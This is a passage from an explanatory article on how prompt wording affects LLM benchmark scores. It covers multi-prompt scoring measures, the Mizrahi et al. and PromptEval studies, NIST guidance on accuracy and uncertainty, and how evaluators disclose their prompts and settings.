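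Much of the relation probably follows from arithmetic. If all eleven versions score 95, the average is 95 and the standard deviation is 0. If one of them fails and scores 30, the average falls to 89 and the standard deviation rises to 19. Any failure that affects only some versions lowers the average and raises the spread, whatever its cause. Some failures were also unsurprising, because some variants contained typos, unrelated background information, or deliberate ambiguity, which can change the task.

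The 12,000 points also represent different tasks, not different wordings of one task. An easy request gets high marks however people phrase it, and a hard one gets mixed marks, so people can't use the relation to choose between two wordings of the same request.

The more useful claim is that technical terms and explicit directions, such as "Validate function parameters" instead of "Check the inputs", make a prompt's scores vary less. Words like "algorithm" were more common in the instructions that did well, but they might only indicate subjects that Qwen-plus handles best. Xie and colleagues provide better evidence. They used a program to add such terms and directions to prompts, and report that the variation in scores fell by 40.7% for code generation. But the additions may also narrow the task, in which case the original and revised prompts don't set the same task.

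Attempts to predict whether a model will answer a particular wording of a question correctly have gone badly so far. In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) built a dataset, PromptSET, from 11,469 trivia questions with nine rewordings each. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether it would answer questions from TriviaQA correctly. It predicted success on nearly all of them, and was right 49% of the time. A classifier trained on the data was right 66% of the time.

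On the harder questions from HotpotQA, the best method's predictions were right 71% of the time. Predicting failure every time would have been right about 89% of the time, since the models answered only about 11% of these prompts correctly, based on the reported error rates.

A predictor can also do fairly well on this task by identifying hard questions, even if it can't predict the effect of wording. To isolate that effect, a test could give the predictor two versions of the same question, only one of which the model answers correctly, and have it pick that one. Some of the rewordings also change the question's meaning. One replaces "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" with "At which geographical location", which makes answers other than Khartoum defensible.

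### A short procedure

Since nobody can yet predict the effect of an edit reliably, someone who wants to know whether it helped has to test it:

1. Set aside some test items, and don't look at them while editing. Decide how large a gain would justify the change.
2. Run the old and the new prompt on the same development items, with the same settings and several times each. Use the complete prompt that the product will use.
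3. Count the items that each prompt wins, and compute the lead and its standard error.
4. Read the answers that changed. Some may be correct answers that the parser missed, or signs that the edit changed the task.
5. If there were several candidates, pick one. Run it and the old prompt on the test items once, and report that result.
6. Before recommending the idea to others, try it in other wordings, on other tasks and with other models.

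The result holds for the model tested, but providers often update and withdraw models. Mitra and Mahmud cite a 2024 study of models that detect offensive text, in which Ma and colleagues found that 10.9% of individual predictions got worse after the provider updated the model. By the time Quiroz-Gutierrez's article appeared, most users could no longer choose GPT-4o, the model that the advice to be rude was based on.

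After a model update, the evaluator should rerun both the old and the new prompt, not just the winner. Even if the winner still scores well, the new model may do just as well without the edit. In that case, the extra instruction only makes the prompt longer and may interfere with instructions added later.

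## Scoring a model over many prompts

An evaluator who has scores from several prompts must decide which number to publish, and the choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company that will always use one prompt, a tester worried about skilled attackers and the owner of a public leaderboard want to know different things about the same model. Evaluators should decide what they want to know before the test, because it also determines which prompts to run and how many.

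### Four scores from the same results

Here are invented scores for two models under five task-preserving prompts. Suppose that the benchmark is so large that chance plays no part, and that its creators published prompt 1 with it:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82% | 80% | 79% | 78% | 61% |
| Model B | 74% | 85% | 72% | 69% | 70% |

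Which model is better depends on how the evaluator sums up each row:

| Score | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt (prompt 1) | 82% | 74% | A |
| Best prompt for each model | 82% | 85% | B |
| Average over the prompts | 76% | 74% | A |
| Worst prompt for each model | 61% | 69% | B |

Using one standard prompt takes the least compute, and everyone can run the same one. Any effect the prompt has on all models equally cancels out when they are compared, so this method works well for distinguishing models that differ a lot. But the choice of prompt is arbitrary. If the creators had published prompt 2 instead, B would have won by 5 points. A published prompt may also become easier than other wordings over time, because developers can train their models on it.

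A model's score on its best prompt shows what a skilled user can get out of it. This is the right score for a company that will tune its prompt anyway, and for a test of dangerous abilities, since an attacker will keep trying prompts until one works. But the score also depends on how many prompts were tried. Suppose two models are equally good, and the true accuracies of their possible prompts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of 10 prompts will be about 3.1 points above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 6.5. A developer who tries 1,000 prompts on its own model and 10 on a rival's can therefore find a lead of 3.4 points between equal models. Retesting the winning prompts on new items removes the luck from their scores, but it won't remove this lead, because the developer did find a better prompt. A fair comparison has to search equally hard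 for a good prompt for each model.

Averaging over plausible prompts comes closest to ordinary use, where people phrase the same request in many ways. But the evaluator has to decide which prompts are plausible, and that choice can change the ranking. Suppose the evaluator adds two near-copies of prompt 5, and both models score the same on them as on the original. A's average falls to 71.7% and B's to 72.9%, so B is now ahead, although neither model has changed. Sampling wordings from real users would justify giving common phrasings more weight, but many benchmark questions have never been asked by a user.

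The worst score matters to someone who needs the model to work however people phrase things, but it can depend on a single prompt. Without prompt 5, the worst scores would be 78% for A and 69% for B, and A would win on this measure too. The worst score also keeps falling as the evaluator tries more prompts. In the bell-curve example, it is 3.1 points below the middle with 10 prompts and 6.5 points below with 1,000.

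A low quantile avoids that problem. The 5% quantile is the score that only 5% of prompts fall below, and in the same example it settles at about 3.3 points below the middle as the evaluator adds prompts. Estimating it takes many prompts, though, because 5% of ten prompts is only half a prompt.

### The first large multi-prompt test

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) proposed that evaluators test a model on a set of paraphrases instead of a single prompt, and summarize the scores in a way that suits the purpose of the evaluation. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write new instructions for 25 tasks from two benchmarks, LMENTRY, which has simple language exercises such as writing a word without a given letter, and BIG-bench Hard, which has puzzles. They then removed the faulty instructions by hand, about 10% in one benchmark and 16% in the other. This left about 240 instructions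 per task for LMENTRY and 175 for BIG-bench Hard. They ran up to 16 open models, each with at most 15 billion parameters, on at most 100 items per task.

To measure how well the instructions agreed on the ranking of the models, they used Kendall's W. Suppose that $m$ instructions each rank $n$ models. Add up the ranks that each model receives, and let $S$ be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. W divides $S$ by the largest value it can take:

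$$W = \frac{S}{S_{\max}}, \qquad S_{\max} = \frac{m^2\,n\,(n^2-1)}{12}$$

W is 1 if all the instructions rank the models identically, because the models' rank totals are then as far apart as possible. It is close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated, because the totals are then nearly equal. With hundreds of instructions, W nearly equals the average rank correlation between pairs of rankings.

W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. On another 14 tasks, each with 7 to 12 instructions written by people, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.91, so the disagreement isn't limited to machine-written paraphrases. In one of the most extreme cases, a model called T0pp ranked first of 11 under one instruction and ninth under another. Of about 15,000 possible pairs of instructions for that task, this pair produced the rankings that differed most, so it is weak evidence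 of what an ordinary change of wording does. The low values of W on LMENTRY are better evidence because they are based on all the instructions.

Some of the disagreement comes from small samples. The task of writing a word without a given letter seems to have had 26 items, one per letter, since the reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/26. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in one instruction raised Flan-T5-XL's accuracy from 19% to 81%, which would be an increase from 5 correct items to 21. That change is probably too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily reverse the ranking of two models whose accuracies are 10 points apart.

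Scoring probably contributed to the instability too. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Mizrahi and colleagues tested separately, scored 4% when asked which of two words was longer, and 70% when the words were in quotation marks. Guessing would give about 50%, so the scoring program probably failed to recognise many of the replies. Mizrahi and colleagues found an apparent error in LMENTRY's scoring program on another task, and they scored BIG-bench Hard by exact text matching. Their results therefore show that one prompt was a poor basis for ranking these models with these scoring methods, but they don't show how much of the instability came from the models' answers.

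They define four measures. MaxP is a model's score with its best instruction, for developers who will build one application around a fixed prompt. AvgP is the average over all instructions, which they recommend to developers who present a new model. The third, saturation, measures how close the two are, and the fourth, the combined performance score (CPS), multiplies saturation by MaxP:

$$\text{Sat} = 1-(\text{MaxP}-\text{AvgP}), \qquad \text{CPS} = \text{Sat}\times\text{MaxP}$$

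They intend the CPS for choosing a model for a product with many uses, such as a chatbot. In the invented example, model A has a saturation of 1 − (0.82 − 0.76) = 0.94 and a CPS of 0.77. Model B scores higher on its best prompt but drops more on the others, so its saturation is 0.89 and its CPS is slightly lower, at 0.76.

A model's CPS can fall when the model improves. Suppose a model averages 50% over 100 prompts and reaches 80% with the best one. Its saturation is 0.7, so its CPS is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If its accuracy with that prompt rises to 90% and nothing else changes, the average rises to 50.1%, saturation falls to 0.601, and the CPS falls to 0.54. Reporting the best score and the average separately avoids this problem and tells the reader more.

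A model's score with its best instruction can be much higher than its average across instructions. On an LMENTRY task about rhymes, Falcon-Instruct 7B and Vicuna 13B tied for first place with their best instructions, at 74%, but averaged 17% and 15%. On most tasks, the top three models under the benchmark's original instruction were not the top three by either measure.

The original instructions also weren't typical. In tests of four OpenAI models, the original instruction beat the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases, and for the oldest model, davinci, it scored 21 points higher on average. This may be because benchmark creators write instructions more carefully than a paraphrasing model does. The models may also have seen the original instructions in training. Mizrahi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sun and colleagues in which models did better on instructions from their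 training than on new paraphrases. A score from a standard prompt will therefore tend to overestimate a model's average score over wordings.

Evaluators may not need to check paraphrases by hand if they only want to rank models. When Mizrahi and colleagues put the faulty paraphrases back, the rankings by each measure hardly changed, with an average Kendall's tau of about 0.95 or more (excluding the task with the scoring error). But faulty prompts can lower every model's score without changing the ranking, so an evaluator who wants to report the average score still has to remove instructions that describe the wrong task.

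Running every item under hundreds of prompts takes a lot of compute, and an evaluator who needs only the average can avoid it. For the OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues drew a random paraphrase for each item, scored the whole set, and repeated this 20 times. Even a single pass gives an unbiased estimate of the average. With the variances assumed earlier for a benchmark of 500 items, giving each item its own random prompt lowers the standard error from 2.9 points to 2.1 for the same 500 answers, because the prompts' effects mostly cancel out. But no prompt gets enough items for a score of its own, so the evaluator can't estimate the best score, the worst score or the spread.

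### Estimating the scores of 100 templates

In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates the spread of a model's scores across prompts from a small share of the answers. They tested it most extensively on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Running 100 prompt templates on every question takes 1.4 million answers per model. PromptEval estimates the distribution of the 100 scores from about 28,000 answers, as many as two ordinary evaluations take.

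With that budget, each template gets only about five questions per subject. At a true accuracy of 70%, a score from five questions has a standard error of about 20 points, so the raw scores of the 100 templates would be spread widely even if the templates were equally good. PromptEval deals with this by using what each answer reveals about both the template and the question:

1. Choose which template-question pairs to run. The program repeatedly takes a template that has had the fewest questions so far and gives it one of the questions that the fewest templates have had. This keeps both counts balanced.
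2. Run the model on those pairs and mark each answer right (1) or wrong (0).
3. Fit a statistical model in which every template $i$ has a strength $\theta_i$ and every question $j$ has a difficulty $\beta_j$. The probability of a correct answer is

$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

4. Fill in the pairs that weren't run with these probabilities. If $J$ is the number of questions, the estimated score of template $i$ is

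$$\hat{S}_i = \frac{1}{J}\left[\sum_{j\ \text{run}} Y_{ij} + \sum_{j\ \text{not run}} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}\right]$$

5. Sort the 100 estimated scores and read off the quantiles. The median is the score in the middle, and about five templates fall below the 5% quantile.

The formula in step 3 comes from educational testing, where $\theta$ is a pupil's ability. With a template at $\theta = 0$, the model has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty −1 and a 12% chance for one of difficulty 2. A better template with $\theta = 0.5$ raises these chances to 82% and 18%.

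In step 4, for example, suppose a subject has 200 questions and a template was tested on 5 of them and got 4 right. If the fitted model predicts an average of 71% on the other 195, the estimate is (4 + 195 × 0.71)/200 ≈ 71%, rather than the raw 80%. If those 5 questions happened to be easy, the model adjusts for that through its question difficulties.

Estimating a separate strength for each of 100 templates from so few answers is still hard. Maia Polo and colleagues got better results by predicting a template's strength from its features, such as whether it contains colons or dashes, or from an embedding of its text. The program then has to learn only how much each feature matters, and answers from one template help estimate the strength of similar ones. The medians were accurate with as few as 200 answers per subject, less than 1% of the total. The 95% quantile and the 5% quantile, which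 shows how badly a model can do, usually required more answers.

### What PromptEval assumes

The formula has no term for an interaction between prompts and questions, so a template that is stronger than another has to be better on every question, though not by the same number of percentage points. Real prompts don't behave like this, as GPT-4o's large swings in opposite directions on single questions showed. If a template happens to be tested on a few questions that its wording helps with, PromptEval will overestimate its score on the rest. These errors can cancel out in the median of 100 templates, but they make it risky to trust the estimate for any single template.

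Maia Polo and colleagues prove that the estimated quantiles approach the true ones as the numbers of templates and questions grow, but the proof assumes that the formula is correct and that its parameters also approach their true values. It doesn't give the size of the error with 100 templates. Using features also assumes that templates with the same features score about the same. If one of them contains a phrase that lowers the model's score, its estimated score will still be almost the same as the others', so the method could miss the prompts that a worst-case test is meant to find.

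The evaluator also has to supply the pool of templates. Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that this replaces the choice of one prompt with the choice of a set. They suggest reading the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what a user with no such skill would get. This reading is only as good as the pool's resemblance to the prompts such people would write. It fits their 100 MMLU templates poorly, because a program made them by varying details such as separators. An expert wouldn't be restricted to those templates, and an inexperienced user is more likely to leave out information than to use an odd separator.

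To check the method, Maia Polo and colleagues tested 15 open models on MMLU with all 100 templates. Each model's scores varied relatively little over the whole benchmark, and Llama 3 70B came first with every template. But within single subjects, the best and worst templates were about 10 points apart for most models.

Much of that difference probably arises because a subject has only about 250 questions on average. With the interaction and run-to-run noise assumed earlier, a template's score on 250 questions would vary by about 1.5 points even if no template were better overall, and the best and worst of 100 templates would be almost 8 points apart. On 14,000 questions, the same effects would separate them by only about 1 point. Templates could therefore differ by 10 points in a subject even if they are nearly equal on average but suit different questions.

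PromptEval can also measure how much a result depends on the wording of a judge's prompt. Maia Polo and colleagues wrote 100 prompts asking GPT-4o mini to judge four similarly capable models. The order of the models changed under 36% of the prompts. Some prompts also raised the scores of all four, which wouldn't affect a ranking.

### Official guidance

NIST's report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), distinguishes two meanings of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions of the same kind that the benchmark might have contained.

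Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy can have the same estimate, such as 80%, but different margins of error. The margin for benchmark accuracy reflects only the variation in the model's answers, because the selection of questions isn't a source of error. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, according to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work. The usual standard error formula gives a valid interval for generalised accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy.

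Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and recommend generalised linear mixed models as one way to analyse such data. These mixed models are closely related to the formula in PromptEval, but they treat question difficulties as random draws from a larger pool. They gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simpler methods did, but they require more assumptions.

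Generalised accuracy, as they define it, extends a result to other questions, not to other prompts. But the same distinction applies to prompts. An evaluator can report a model's accuracy under the ten prompts in a test, or its accuracy under all prompts of that kind. For 500 questions and ten prompts, run once each, the variances assumed earlier give these standard errors:

| | These ten prompts | All similar prompts |
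|---|---|---|
| These 500 questions | 0.2 points | 0.7 points |
| All similar questions | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |

Any of the four could appear beside the same score, so a reader who sees "± 0.2" can't tell whether the model is that predictable or the evaluator has answered the narrowest of the four questions.

The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to score all models' outputs in the same way, but to choose prompts according to their aim. Evaluators who want to know what a model is capable of may tune the prompt to that model. The guide suggests reporting the mean for typical performance and a worst-case statistic for risk assessment. The worst case for the public is sometimes the highest score, as in a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks.

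The guide suggests splitting the items into three separate sets: two to five items for manual trials, 70–80% for tuning the prompt, and 20–30% for the final score. On a benchmark of 500 items, that leaves 100 to 150 for the final score, which gives a standard error of 3 to 4 points at 80% accuracy. This is precise enough to show that tuning turned a failing model into a competent one, but not to rank two good models. The guide gives the percentages as a rule of thumb, and evaluators with a large benchmark can keep a larger share for the final score. It also recommends recording every change to the prompt, the reason for it and its effect, which lets readers see how much searching went into the result.

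Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes NIST's draft on running benchmarks as warning that a statistical analysis may fail to account for prompt format. The Princeton researchers want NIST to also recommend that evaluators report how scores change when they rephrase the instructions. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, in more than 500 benchmark runs. The agents often coped with technical faults, such as a service that timed out, but remained vulnerable to reworded requests. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while a combined measure of reliability, which includes robustness to rewording, improved only slightly. That finding covers a few benchmarks, and the researchers call it preliminary.

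### What evaluators disclose about their prompts

Few benchmarks follow this advice. Messing surveyed ten and found none that separated out the variance due to prompts. Two of them, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, publish confidence intervals, but these account only for the uncertainty from sampling items.

Brittlebench is an exception. For each model and kind of edit, Romanou and colleagues report both the largest drop from the original score and the range between the best and worst scores. Claude Opus 4.5 lost up to 1.9 points when they padded the prompt with extra characters, but the range was 3.3 points, so some padding raised its score. But both figures depend on the number of edits tried, so an average over the edits would be easier to compare.

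Laboratories have often not published the prompts they use to score their models. Mizrahi and colleagues noted in 2024 that the reports on GPT-4, Gemini, PaLM and LLaMA didn't disclose their instruction templates. One possible reason is that published prompts can end up in training data.

The broadest recent evidence comes from *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which collected about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. The paper checked whether each result came with the minimum settings needed to rerun the test, which for ordinary benchmarks were the temperature and the limit on reply length. Once the results were grouped by model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one required setting. For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both the developer and an outside group had published scores. The outside groups reported 16.6% of the required settings on average, and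 the developers reported none.

These figures don't measure how often evaluators disclose their prompts, because the prompt wasn't among the required settings. Some settings may also have been reported in the original papers but not in the databases and leaderboards that Reuel and colleagues used. Still, an evaluator who doesn't state the temperature seems unlikely to have described twenty templates and where they came from.

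When reports leave out the prompts, settings and scoring method, readers can't find out why scores disagree. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than the study's threshold of 5%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, which the threshold doesn't take into account.

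### A model reporting statement

A report should make clear which of the four scores it contains and how widely the result applies. It should give the number and source of the prompts, since twenty paraphrases of one sentence cover less variation than twenty prompts written by different people. It should also list what the prompts had in common, because a spread over wordings doesn't include the effect of, say, reordering the options. A report comparing two models should also give the number of prompts under which each model scored higher, and the average difference between their scores with its standard error.

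For a single model, a short paragraph is enough. This one is invented, and its numbers follow from the variances assumed earlier:

> Model M (version of 2 November 2026, reasoning off) answered 500 four-option questions under 20 templates. The evaluators ran each template twice, at temperature 1 and with a limit of 1,000 tokens per reply, for a total of 20,000 answers. One template is the benchmark's own. The evaluators wrote four more, and a language model reworded these five to produce the other 15. Two people checked that every template preserved the task, and nobody removed a template after seeing its score. The templates differ in wording and layout but not in the order of the options. Average accuracy was 70.4%, with a 95% interval of 66.9% to 73.9% for similar questions and templates. Template scores ranged from 66.1% to 74.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The benchmark's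 own template scored 72.1%. 4% of the marks changed between two runs of the same template. A program read the letter after the last "Answer:" in each reply. It found no letter in 0.4% of replies, which count as wrong. The templates, replies and scoring program are public.
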